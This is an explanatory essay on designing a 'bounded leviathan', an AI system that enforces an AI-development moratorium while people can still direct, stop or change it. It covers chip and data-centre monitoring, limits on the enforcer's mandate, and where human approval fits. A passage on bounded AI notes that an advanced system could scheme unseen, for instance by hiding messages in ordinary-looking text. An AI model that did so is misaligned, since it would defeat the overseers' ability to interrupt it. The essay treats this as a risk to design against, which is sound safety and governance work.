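# Bounded leviathan: keeping human control over an AI that enforces rules

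## What a bounded leviathan is and where the idea comes from

An AI leviathan is a hypothetical AI system, or a public agency equipped with AI, strong enough to enforce security rules on everyone, including states. Its advocates usually want it to enforce a moratorium, which is a ban on developing AI beyond a stated level of capability or computing power. A bounded leviathan is an AI leviathan that people can still direct, stop and change. The word "leviathan" comes from Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher whose *Leviathan* (1651) defended a sovereign powerful enough to end civil war. The phrase "bounded leviathan" is much more recent, and its origin is unclear. A 2024 essay credits it to the economist Samuel Hammond, but the phrase does not appear in the series of essays that the credit seems to be based on.

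Nobody has built an AI leviathan, bounded or not, and the literature on the idea is thin, mostly short passages in works about other subjects. Those passages raise a hard design problem for enforcement AI ("the enforcer" for short), an AI system that detects breaches of rules and acts, or directs others to act, against them. The enforcer may lose speed or force if people can interrupt it, but if they can't, they have no remedy when it goes wrong.

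### Why a moratorium needs an enforcer

Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that works on scenarios for AI risk, put the case for a moratorium simply in its 2024 essay *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory*: don't build the technology that could destroy humanity. Less powerful AI would remain available, and people could lift the ban later if they found good enough safeguards. The technology at issue is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. (LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, uses nearly the same definition, with the agricultural revolution as a further yardstick.)

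Advocates would set the limit in different places. The physicist Anthony Aguirre would stop short of general-purpose systems that compete with or surpass human experts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, proposed in *Time* to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and to lower the cap as training algorithms improve. He would also track every sale of GPUs (the chips used for training), exempt no government or military, and accept airstrikes on a rogue data centre. Accepting airstrikes follows from the rest of the plan, because a ban that binds armies needs someone prepared to use force against them.

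An example with invented numbers shows how effective the enforcer must be. Suppose keeping to the ban is worth 1 to a state, a successful breach is worth G, and a stopped breach brings a penalty of P. Let e be the enforcer's effectiveness, the share of real breaches it stops in time. The state gains more on average by breaking the ban whenever (1 − e)G − eP is greater than 1, so the enforcer deters it only if e is at least (G − 1)/(G + P). With no penalty, the enforcer must be 90% effective if G is 10 and 99% effective if G is 100. With a penalty of 10, those figures fall to 45% and 90%.

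This calculation assumes that the state is rational and knows e, which may be unrealistic. Still, it explains why people who regard transformative AI as a decisive prize want a very strong enforcer. The bigger the prize, the fewer breaches the enforcer can miss and still deter cheating. Punishing breaches lets it miss more of them, but an enforcer can punish a great power against its will only if it is stronger than that power.

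Existing arms control has no such body, and its results are mixed. Convergence Analysis considers nuclear non-proliferation since the Cold War largely successful, except for North Korea, and disarmament less so. It also doubts how well this record applies to AI, because thieves can copy a trained AI model but not a warhead, and AI's peaceful uses give everybody a reason to keep building it.

### From Hobbes to a global enforcement agency

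Hobbes wrote about the same predicament among individuals, who can all hurt one another and don't trust one another to hold back. In a 2023 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, Hammond summarised the way out as handing policing to a higher power and giving up the "natural liberty" to attack each other in return for peace. Hobbes called that higher power an "artificial man". *Lev-AI-athan*, a recent essay on Hobbes and AI, treats it as a piece of engineering whose legitimacy depends mostly on whether it works.

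Hobbes would have rejected a bounded leviathan, because he held that sovereign power must be absolute. He argued that anyone who sets a judge above the sovereign has only made a new sovereign, who will need a judge in turn. The argument still has force, since a committee put in charge of an AI enforcer would become the sovereign. Constitutional government is the usual reply to Hobbes. It divides power among bodies that check one another, so that none needs to be supreme. It is far less clear whether this works when one of those bodies commands a machine that can overpower all the others.

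Hobbes's sovereigns have no sovereign over them, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended Hobbes's argument to the relations between them. In a 2006 paper, he defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to control its domain and to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world democracy, a world tyranny, a dominant AI, and a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement would all qualify. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered rival powers that want a treaty on their vital security interests and an outside agency to enforce it. He concluded that the agency would in effect have to be a singleton, "a global superintelligent Leviathan". No state will yield its vital interests to an agency that it can defeat, so the agency would have to be more powerful than any state.

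Bostrom was fairly hopeful about such an agency, but his reason offers little reassurance to the designers of a moratorium. He was imagining a world in which superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, already exists. The agency's builders might be superintelligent themselves, and so better placed to solve the control problem, which is the problem of getting a powerful AI to do what its makers intend. A moratorium is meant to prevent or at least delay that world, so ordinary humans would build its enforcer.

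Bostrom also allowed that a singleton might strictly limit itself, for instance by doing nothing except enforcing certain treaty rules. A bounded leviathan needs people outside the machine who can make it stop, because a singleton that limits itself can drop the limit whenever it chooses.

### Russell's plan for the bomb

The closest historical precedent for an AI leviathan is a plan for atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed it in his essay *The Bomb and Civilization*, published shortly after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. He wanted an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs. It would control all uranium supplies, take over every existing bomb and bomb factory, and have armed forces large enough to guard them. Russell thought the authority would be "irresistible, and wars would cease".

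Russell proposed to get there through American force. The United States had the only bombs but would soon lose that monopoly, so he thought it should use the time it had to insist that every other country disarm unless it was willing to join the United States in a close alliance with shared military secrets. If "one or two wars" proved necessary, he expected them to be short and to end in American victory. The United States would then lead a new League of Nations.

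Albert Einstein called this policy preventive war and rejected it. He pointed out that no military leader had suggested the United States could make Russia surrender without a costly ground invasion of Europe and Asia. Victory would leave Western Europe in ruins and the winners policing the Soviet Union for generations. Einstein preferred a federal world government that the Soviet bloc could join when it was ready. Edward Teller, later known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, also argued for world government at one point. The physicist Niels Bohr tried to prevent the arms race through talks with Moscow. He interested Franklin Roosevelt in the idea but failed to persuade Winston Churchill at a bad meeting, and Roosevelt deferred to Churchill. None of these plans succeeded, and the Soviet Union ended the four-year American monopoly when it tested a bomb in 1949.

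Einstein had the stronger argument in his exchange with Russell, and his objection also applies to AI. A monopoly on the strongest weapon does not by itself allow anyone to inspect factories or occupy territory, and enforcing a rule about what people build in factories requires both. An AI leviathan might be able to do both, since AI can watch and search as well as destroy. But one of the main fears about transformative AI is that it could slip out of control merely because someone had developed it. Convergence Analysis notes that nobody had to fear this about an atomic arsenal once physicists' early worry that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere proved unfounded.

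Later versions inherit another feature of Russell's plan. His authority was to be international, but the United States would have set it up and led it. In modern terms, the control holders, the people or bodies whose orders the enforcer accepts, would have been largely American, whatever the charter said.

### The AI leviathan as a "theory of victory"

Convergence Analysis borrowed the phrase "theory of victory" from warfare. It means a desired end state together with a believable account of how to reach it. The end state here is existential security, in which the risk of AI destroying humanity or its prospects stays negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough to plan the future carefully. This requires an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. If the yearly chance of failure is constant, the expected time to failure in years is one divided by that chance.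 A thousand years therefore means a 0.1% chance each year, or roughly 10% over a century. At 1% a year, the expected time is only a hundred years, and the chance of failure within that century is about 63%. An enforcer that met the thousand-year standard would have to keep working, and stay accountable to the right people, for longer than most states have lasted.

Convergence Analysis discusses a moratorium, an AI leviathan and "defensive acceleration" (developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones) as possible theories of victory, without choosing between them. It defines an AI leviathan as a "single well-controlled AI system or AI-enhanced agency" with the power to enforce existential security. The same essay also gives a narrower definition, in which transformative AI enforces a monopoly on the development of transformative AI. Under the narrower definition, the agency would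 police AI laboratories, and its mandate (a written statement of which rules it applies, to whom and by what means) could fit in a treaty. The broader definition would charge the agency with humanity's survival, which could give it grounds to intervene almost anywhere.

The leviathan could arise if the first developer of transformative AI imposed a moratorium on everyone else, by force or by what Convergence Analysis calls "superintelligent diplomacy". This is Russell's route with AI as the weapon. Several powers could also set one up by agreement because they fear a world in which many rivals hold transformative AI.

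The unilateral route is attractive because it skips the diplomacy, but it requires somebody to win a race first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that such a race defeats itself. They start from two assumptions that might move the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. On the same assumptions, they argue, a race heightens the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy. The risk of war seems especially acute for a leviathan, because rivals who saw one coming would have a strong motive to attack before it worked. Agreement between states avoids that danger, but it requires much of the cooperation whose absence made an enforcer look necessary.

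The essay offers boundedness as an answer to lock-in, a state of affairs that can no longer be changed, even if people come to see it as a mistake. Convergence Analysis warns that if the builders of an AI leviathan got something wrong, correcting the course might be impossible once the system had power. It says Hammond argues for a "bounded leviathan", over which humanity would retain control, and names two drawbacks. The limitation might make enforcement of the moratorium less effective, and human control would be a point of failure that "malicious (or unwise) actors" could exploit.

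The quoted passage is only two sentences long, but its bracketed word is important. Malicious actors bring about capture, in which control of the enforcer passes to people who use it for ends outside its mandate. Unwise actors can do harm without capturing anything, because they may be the lawful control holders, and security against theft does not stop them from making a terrible decision within their powers.

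The loss of effectiveness is also easy to underrate. In the invented example with a prize of 100 and a penalty of 10, deterrence requires stopping 90% of breaches, so an enforcer that stops 95% deters a calculating state. If waiting for human approval lets enough violators finish first that the figure drops to 85%, the state does better by breaking the ban. Whether approval reduces enforcement that much depends on how fast a breach unfolds and which actions need approval. Convergence Analysis says only that control "might" trade off against enforcement, and anyone would need to look at a particular design to say much more.

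The essay explicitly leaves most of the design open, including who should build the enforcer, when it should receive its powers, and how to make sure it serves humanity's collective interests. Even the decision to build one depends on comparing the danger of the AI itself with the chance that a moratorium would hold without it.

### What Hammond actually wrote

*AI and Leviathan* came out in three parts between 23 August and 11 September 2023. The Foundation for American Innovation, the Washington think tank where Hammond works, republished the series from his newsletter. Part I opens with a thought experiment in which everyone suddenly gets cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. Society can change its norms and stop minding, adapt with lead underwear and shielded walls, or ban the glasses and build an "x-ray Leviathan" to inspect people and punish violators. Universal voluntary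 restraint is unstable, because each person gains by using the glasses whatever the others do. Hammond says AI is barely different from the glasses.

So the enforcement problem is there from the start, but Hammond does not recommend the enforcer. In Part I, the AI leviathan is "a global singleton" that restores order with a Chinese-style system of surveillance and social credit. He places it on one side of a knife edge, with state collapse on the other. He also says he is not arguing for a pause in AI development, "even if we could", so his term is an awkward choice for the later idea of a machine that enforces one.

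Part II of *AI and Leviathan* restates Hobbes in the language of economics. The more technology empowers individuals, the more harm they can do where their freedoms conflict. When that harm is large, a society tends to get either civil conflict or harsh enforcement. Hammond looks for a third way between anarchy and an AI leviathan. This would require governments to build AI tools into their own operations, give up functions that AI makes obsolete, and work out a new social contract. His model of ordered liberty is Switzerland, a federation of 26 highly autonomous cantons.

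The nearest thing to "bounded leviathan" comes early in Part III of *AI and Leviathan*, where Hammond imagines political leaders who reform institutions as fast as AI changes and strike a new balance between central and local power, which he calls "a constrained AI Leviathan". He leaves the details to a Part IV and spends the rest of the essay on what happens if governments do not adapt. Private companies and gated cities take over security and other public services, and by the mid-2040s a group of engineers is about to switch on a superintelligence with no enforcer left who could stop them. Hammond concludes that societies must keep their institutions working until then.

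Part IV seems never to have appeared. In 2024, Convergence Analysis described a three-part series, and the notes to TechFreedom's *AI and State Capacity*, a podcast episode about the essays, link to three. None of the three contains the phrase "bounded leviathan". Hammond may have used it in a talk or a conversation, but more likely Convergence Analysis had "constrained" in mind, wrote "bounded", and attached the phrase to an idea of its own.

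### A limited state and a controllable machine

Hammond's own idea has a precedent in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the power of the state and the power of society stay in rough balance. If society is too weak, the state becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that crushes it. If the state is too weak, it is an "absent Leviathan" that cannot keep order or protect anyone's rights. The corridor lies between these two outcomes, and a country stays inside it only while society is strong enough to keep demanding more from government and resisting its overreach.

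In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They expect AGI to push in both directions at once, because a government that has it can watch everyone, while private groups that have it can overwhelm or evade the government. They examine its effects on individual official decisions, the structure of agencies, and how voters steer the government.

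One of their worries is "perfect enforcement". When monitoring costs almost nothing, officials can punish every small infraction, including those they used to overlook. Their example is a 2022 recall of Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police officers use discretion about rolling stops, but the software made every instance visible to the regulator, which no longer tolerated them. Stopping more breaches is therefore not always an improvement, because some rules are tolerable only when people apply them loosely. A moratorium on dangerous AI suits strict enforcement better than a traffic law does, but a badly drafted one would have the same problem.

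The remedies Bullock and colleagues propose are for states: technology that protects privacy, agencies in which human officials keep real oversight of AI, tools for explaining what an AI system did, and stronger democratic participation. Hammond took a similar view in *The Narrow Path*, a 2025 Center for Humane Technology interview. He thought some kind of surveillance state was probably inevitable, and that the question was what guardrails it would have and who would govern it.

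None of this describes a controllable AI that enforces a worldwide moratorium, even though Bullock lists Convergence Analysis among his affiliations and researchers in each line of work plainly know of the other. The two ideas differ in what limits the leviathan. In the corridor, society has its own power to check the state, since people can vote, sue, strike, leave and, as a last resort, rebel. An AI leviathan is by definition stronger than everyone it governs, including states, so no outside power can check it. Its limits have to be built into the AI and into the arrangements for commanding it. They must also work from the start, because people who discovered a fault later could not overpower it.

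From here on, "bounded leviathan" means only the controllable enforcer that Convergence Analysis sketched, not Hammond's limited state. The corridor is still relevant because Bullock and colleagues warn that if AGI is controllable and nobody has deliberately built processes for decentralised control, very few people will naturally end up making the decisions. That warning would apply to an enforcer that obeys its control holders perfectly.

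## Deciding what the enforcer may do

The danger from an enforcer that perfectly obeys its control holders is limited by what it can do for them, so a designer should settle its mandate before anything else. Enforcement has four functions: detecting a possible breach, attributing it to somebody, judging whether it really breaks the rule, and imposing a sanction. Most legal systems give these functions to different people, and a designer could give one to an AI and leave the rest to people.

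Speeding shows how easily the functions of enforcement can be separated. Newly Possible's *Ideal enforcement* points out that companies with access to a vehicle's systems could already report a speeding driver to the police or ban the driver from their service. They could also build in a speed limiter, which would leave no offence to detect, attribute, judge or punish. Some proposals for AI chips work like the speed limiter. Although they look gentler than punishment, they build the judgment into the hardware, so nobody considers the individual case.

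### What an AI would add to each function

Detection is the natural job for an AI because it means searching more satellite images, electricity records, chip logs and sales documents than any inspectorate could review. But when real breaches are rare, even a good detector can flag mostly innocent sites. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI screens 20,000 data centres, five of which are hiding a banned training run, and that it flags 99% of guilty sites and 1% of innocent ones. It will probably flag all five guilty sites and about 200 innocent ones. Inspectors could visit all 205, but an enforcer that switched off every flagged site would close about 40 innocent data centres for each guilty one.

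Attributing a violation is hard because a data centre may stand in one country, belong to a company in a second and rent its chips to a customer in a third. An AI could connect ownership records, shipments and network traffic much faster than human analysts can. But a state that learned how the AI weighs evidence could plant evidence to incriminate a rival. The accused state would also want to check the finding itself. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that one weakness of national intelligence is that third parties find it hard to verify. An AI's finding based on secret intelligence would have the same weakness, and someone would also have to explain how the AI reached it.

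How far an AI could judge breaches depends on how the rule is worded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that would make many verdicts almost mechanical. The treaty treats any AI development that exceeds its limits without authorisation as an attempt to build superintelligence, so no court has to establish what the developer intended. A machine could decide such cases by counting computing operations, and it would apply the same count to a great power as to anyone else. However, Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude obviously safe systems such as spellcheck. A human official would know to ignore a spellchecker, but an AI judge might not, so humans would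 have to review single cases to catch such errors.

The argument for automating sanctions is that an AI can act faster than people. In the earlier example, keeping to the ban is worth 1 to a state, a successful breach gains it 100 and a stopped one loses it 10, so deterrence requires stopping at least 90% of breaches. If an AI detects 95% of breaches and people act in time on nine-tenths of its reports, they stop 85.5% and deterrence fails. If the AI also imposes the sanction, and does so in time for 99% of the breaches it detects, it stops 94% and deterrence holds. But a false detection then leads to punishment without any human decision, possibly at hundreds of sites on the same day. Automation also gives whoever commands the enforcer the power to punish as well as to monitor.

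An enforcer that only detects can also do harm. Officials who rely on it may see only the breaches it reports, so somebody who tampered with it could hide one country's data centres. But a whistleblower or a rival's satellites can expose the omission, whereas an enforcer with all four functions can act on a false conclusion before anyone else knows about it. Detection alone therefore seems the right starting point, and a designer should add the other functions only where people would be too slow. For a ban on large training runs, whether people would be too slow depends on how long a banned run takes and how soon anyone can find it.

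### Watching chips, data centres and electricity

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also forbid anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full rated speed, sixteen H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an owner who stays under the chip limit can't easily break the training limit. Other plans are more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them set an outright limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

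Koopmanschap and Barten split the monitoring into tracking new chips, preventing misuse of known chips, and finding hidden ones. New chips are relatively easy to follow because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and governments could halt production if they lost track. Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect covert factories in the next few years, because a plant that can make frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret.

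With known chips, inspectors have to learn what the chips are computing without exposing the owner's secrets. Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, describe six largely independent ways to do this. One uses security features inside the chip to log its activity. Two attach devices outside the chip, either taps on the data that passes between chips or sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These three could start with little preparation, though their effectiveness is unclear. The technical methods could be more exact, but Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to get around them until engineers make substantial progress. In 2025, chip-based verification was still mostly a research programme.

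*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes two techniques that could help. In compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, lets inspectors verify it, and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a banned run. The other technique resembles the speed limiter. Engineers might connect 128 chips closely to each other but throttle the link between that group and everything else. The link could carry the text that a finished model produces, but not the much heavier traffic between chips training a model together.

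Hidden data centres are the weak point. For each size of site, the table shows Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on what it looks like, and a calculation of how long a banned run would take there if the chips worked at half their rated speed.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | What shows from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to conceal | 6 hours | 8 months |
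| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on so small a building | 2 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 3 weeks | 64 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 months | 640 years |

Satellites can find a 10,000-chip site fairly reliably if nobody has tried to hide it. A classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is only one open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

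Electricity records are of limited help, since a steady 10-megawatt load could come from an AI data center, a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Ownership records help more. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest can be traced too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They do not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state is actively concealing it.

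The limit therefore determines how good the detector has to be. A violator who wants 10²⁷ FLOP needs a site that satellites can probably see, while one who wants 10²⁴ can use a container for eight months. Small sites are hard to find but slow, so people who find one early have time to deliberate. Fast breaches need large sites, most of which would already be on the register. Throttled links and power switches at these sites could stop a run without an AI judging anybody. This weakens the argument for giving an AI all four functions, at least for this ban. This reasoning doesn't cover a state that expels the inspectors and trains openly, but an AI could stop that state only by sabotage or armed force.

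### Which sanctions people can reverse

Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyse how to respond to a breach, but some of the controls they describe would also work as reversible sanctions. Inspectors could power down any chips whose use they can't verify and keep checking that the chips stay off. As a last resort, they could cut the power to a whole site from a single point. Chips could also carry a licence in their firmware and stop working unless somebody renews it.

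Against a defiant state, Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then escalate to other means of disrupting its AI development. Governments can lift sanctions and export controls, though they can't restore the lost trade. They can't reverse an airstrike. They also can't reverse the deletion of a trained model unless a copy exists, in which case the deletion achieves nothing.

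Even a power cut is reversible only for people who can wait. A company may go bankrupt in the month it takes to clear its name, and a hospital that runs its diagnostics on the same chips can't wait at all. Someone must also be able to undo the sanction, because a licensing authority could lose its keys and leave every chip that depends on them permanently unusable. Still, if any sanctions are automated, these should come first. In the screening example, a two-day power cut at 200 innocent sites would be an expensive nuisance, but far less harmful than 200 airstrikes, which would amount to a war. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

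### Why the mandate may have to grow

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP works only while training a dangerous model takes more than that. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the amount needed has historically fallen threefold each year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 H100s today, at that rate 100 would be enough in just over four years, and a single chip in a little over eight. Progress can also come suddenly. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

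The control holders would then have to let the ban fail or extend monitoring to personal machines. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, but they doubt that anyone could monitor these machines, and they think it would be wrong to try. The rule "Nobody may train a dangerous model" can go from covering some hundreds of data centres in practice to covering every laptop, without any change in its wording.

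Scher and colleagues would slow the trend by restricting research into better methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. If restrictions cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the fall from 10,000 chips to 100 would take eleven years instead of four, and the fall to a single chip nearly 23. That would be a large gain, but the mandate would still have expanded to cover people instead of their computers. Checking whether a scientist is working on a forbidden idea is arguably more intrusive than counting chips. It is also a poor task for an AI judge, because there is no number to compare with a limit.

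A temporary moratorium needs far less. If efficiency triples every year, the cluster needed for a given task shrinks by a factor of 243 over five years, so a task that took 100,000 chips at the start would take about 400. Satellites would probably miss a site of that size, but it is still far bigger than a home computer, and a chip register would cover most of the machines that could do the work. Over ten years the factor is 59,000, and two chips would be enough. Controlling data centres alone could realistically be enough for ten or twenty years, as some people hope, only if research also slows or AI is much further from being dangerous when the moratorium starts.

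Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. If safety research ran late, the control holders of a temporary ban would face the same choice between wider monitoring and giving up. A designer can at least ensure that they make that choice openly by defining the enforcer's mandate in terms of hardware, such as clusters above a stated size. The enforcer then has no authority over smaller machines unless somebody amends the rule, although it will become less effective until they do.

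### Perfect enforcement and the size of the mandate

On ForeCast, the podcast of the research organisation Forethought, Hammond argues that using AI to enforce existing laws perfectly would be effectively totalitarian. This extends the point about Tesla's rolling stops to every law.

Officials overlook some things out of good sense and others because watching takes too much staff time. In a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, the policy writer Dean Ball imagined an intelligence service whose few thousand analysts become millions of AI agents. Following one ordinary person isn't worth an analyst's time now, but it might be worth an AI agent's, without any change in the law.

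This is a strong argument against having an enforcer apply every law, but a much weaker one against giving it a single rule that hardly anyone could break by accident, since breaking it would involve buying half a million dollars' worth of chips. If the enforcer watched only data centres above 10 megawatts, it would have between 335 and 1,325 sites to cover, according to a 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite (probably an undercount). Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement* grants that enforcing every criminal law to the letter is particularly appealing for the most depraved crimes. If a banned training run could kill everyone, it belongs with those crimes. People who doubt the danger will consider it closer to jaywalking and find the same enforcement outrageous.

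The argument becomes stronger again as the mandate grows. An enforcer that inspected every laptop would need something close to a surveillance state, even if it enforced only one rule. The number of people it watches therefore matters at least as much as the number of rules. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, even a narrow mandate could reach ordinary households within about a decade.

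Scher and colleagues answer a similar objection to their treaty. They admit that governments could abuse its central monitoring and tracking of researchers, but they think the alternative is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave control of it with one to ten people. Even if they are right, that comparison doesn't make surveillance of personal computers tolerable, and they don't claim that it does. Hammond's argument is compatible with AI enforcement under a narrow mandate, provided the mandate is hard to widen.

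### Limiting what the machine can do

The enforcer may misread its written mandate, or a control holder may order the enforcer to exceed it. Designers could train the enforcer to refuse unlawful orders, but they could also build it without the abilities it would need to act outside its job. Mateusz worked out the general idea behind this second approach at Convergence Analysis, in *Bounded AI might be viable*, but didn't apply it to enforcement.

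A bounded AI in this sense can have large effects, but only inside a chosen domain and within set limits. Its designer has to establish how large its effects could become, inside the domain and outside it, and how easily people could interrupt them. The larger or less certain the effects, the more reliably people must be able to interrupt them. The designer also gives the system uneven abilities, strong where the task needs them and weak where they would make it dangerous. One of Mateusz's examples is a laboratory assistant that can search for new drugs and test them, but is poor at persuading people and can't copy itself elsewhere. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, already fits the description by default.

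Limits of this kind also bind the people who control the enforcer. If the detecting system has no connection to the power switches, nobody can use it to shut down a rival's data centres, whatever their authority.

Detection fits the idea well. A detector has to read images, power records and chip logs, but it doesn't need to write software or understand politics, and its only output could be a list of sites for inspectors. Attribution fits less well. Working out who is behind a shell company, or whether someone planted the evidence, takes a good understanding of how people deceive each other, which is close to the skill that Mateusz would deny the laboratory assistant. Sanctions fit worst. An enforcer that can overpower a state that breaks a treaty can also overpower one that complies, and Mateusz calls a domain high-risk when its useful abilities are hard to separate from its harmful ones.

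It isn't clear that anyone can build such uneven systems on purpose. In early 2025, Mateusz gave the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which answered doctoral-level questions but couldn't play tic-tac-toe well, but said it wasn't clear how long such gaps would last. These gaps were accidents of training, so a designer can't count on them. A commenter on the post added that, with current understanding, it seems hard to get excellent reasoning in a narrow field without also getting general reasoning about things like taking over the world. A weak model can also become a strong one if someone connects it to other software.

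Mateusz also discusses objections to an older proposal, Tool AI, which would answer questions and recommend actions but never act by itself. An AI that acts is often more useful, so its owners have a reason to bend the restriction, and a vague definition lets them do so while technically complying. A capable enough system might also find that acting serves its goals. Mateusz claims only that bounded AI reduces these problems. For an enforcer, the pressure from owners could be acute, because each time a violator finishes a run while officials are still reading the report, somebody will propose letting the detector stop runs automatically.

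The same arrangement might also fail because people can't interrupt a plan they don't know about. Mateusz warns that an advanced system could scheme without any sign people can see, for instance by hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. When a commenter asked how bounded AI differed from corrigibility, the property of an AI that accepts correction, Mateusz replied that bounded systems would not be powerful enough to need full corrigibility. That may be true of a detector that passes its findings to human inspectors, but it can't be true of an AI leviathan that is stronger than every state.

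## Deciding where people must approve its actions

Passing a detector's findings to human inspectors limits the enforcer only if somebody has settled which findings need a human decision, and when. Requiring that decision before the sanction can prevent a mistake but takes time, while leaving it until afterwards avoids the delay but means people must repair what harm they can. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) call measures taken before or during an action "control" and later review "oversight". They add that oversight can prevent a failure only if it triggers some form of control.

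### Four places for a human decision

Under the strictest arrangement, a person approves every sanction. The enforcer reports that a data centre seems to be running a banned training job, a reviewer examines the evidence, and the site keeps running until the reviewer agrees to stop it. This is usually the slowest option, and the wait grows with the number of alarms. It should also produce the fewest wrongful sanctions, if reviewers can tell real violations from false alarms. Manheim and Homewood warn that some systems include a person only as a formality, so the process is still essentially automatic.

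Control holders can instead approve a class of sanctions in advance. In January they might authorise the enforcer to cut the power to any site with more than 10,000 unregistered chips, and in March it could do so within seconds because they have already deliberated. But they have to describe cases they have not yet seen, and if their description is slightly too broad, they authorise every wrongful sanction that fits it.

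With a veto window, the enforcer announces a sanction and carries it out after, say, twelve hours unless somebody objects. This caps the delay, and an unreachable reviewer can't block enforcement. But silence counts as consent, so the number of errors depends on how many cases people review in time. Someone who wanted a wrongful sanction to pass could overwhelm reviewers by setting off hundreds of other alarms on the same day.

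Reviewing actions afterwards doesn't slow enforcement, but the reviewers have to be able to find an error and then undo it, or at least limit the damage. Review works tolerably well for bank fraud, Manheim and Homewood's example, because a bank can reverse a bad payment if it notices soon enough. After an airstrike, reviewers can compensate the survivors, punish whoever was careless and try to prevent the next mistake.

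### What reviewers do to the error rate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the enforcer checks 10,000 sites a day and one of them has a breach. It detects 99% of breaches and raises a false alarm at 0.1% of innocent sites, or about ten a day. Only about 9% of its alarms are therefore correct, even though it flags innocent sites a tenth as often as the detector in the earlier screening example.

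Adding reviewers who are right 90% of the time cuts wrongful sanctions from ten a day to about one, because they approve only a tenth of the false alarms. The share of sanctions that are right rises from 9% to 47%. But the reviewers also reject a tenth of the real alarms, so the share of breaches caught falls from 99% to 89%.

Over a year, the reviewers spare about 3,300 innocent sites and let through 36 more breaches, or roughly 91 sites spared for each additional breach. Whether that is a good trade depends on the sanction. It surely is if the sanction is an airstrike. But if the sanction is an hour without power, and a missed breach could end in catastrophe, the reviewers may be doing more harm than good. They could also undermine deterrence. In the earlier example, a state gained 100 from a successful breach, lost 10 from a stopped one, and gained 1 from keeping to the ban. The enforcer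 must stop 90% of breaches before cheating is no better for the state than complying, so at 89% cheating is still slightly better.

These figures leave out review time. If each alarm takes a team of inspectors two days, eleven alarms a day will keep 22 teams busy. An agency with ten teams would close five cases a day and fall behind by six. After a month it would have 180 cases waiting, and a new one would wait about five weeks. A hidden site with 1,000 chips, running at half speed, needs about three weeks to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose. So an understaffed agency could miss even the slow breaches that were expected to leave people time to think.

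### Stopping first and deciding later

A reversible automatic hold lets the enforcer act quickly while leaving the decisions that need judgment to people. The enforcer pauses the suspected run at once, perhaps by throttling the links between chips, and the hold lapses unless a person confirms it within a set time. Only people can turn the hold into a lasting sanction.

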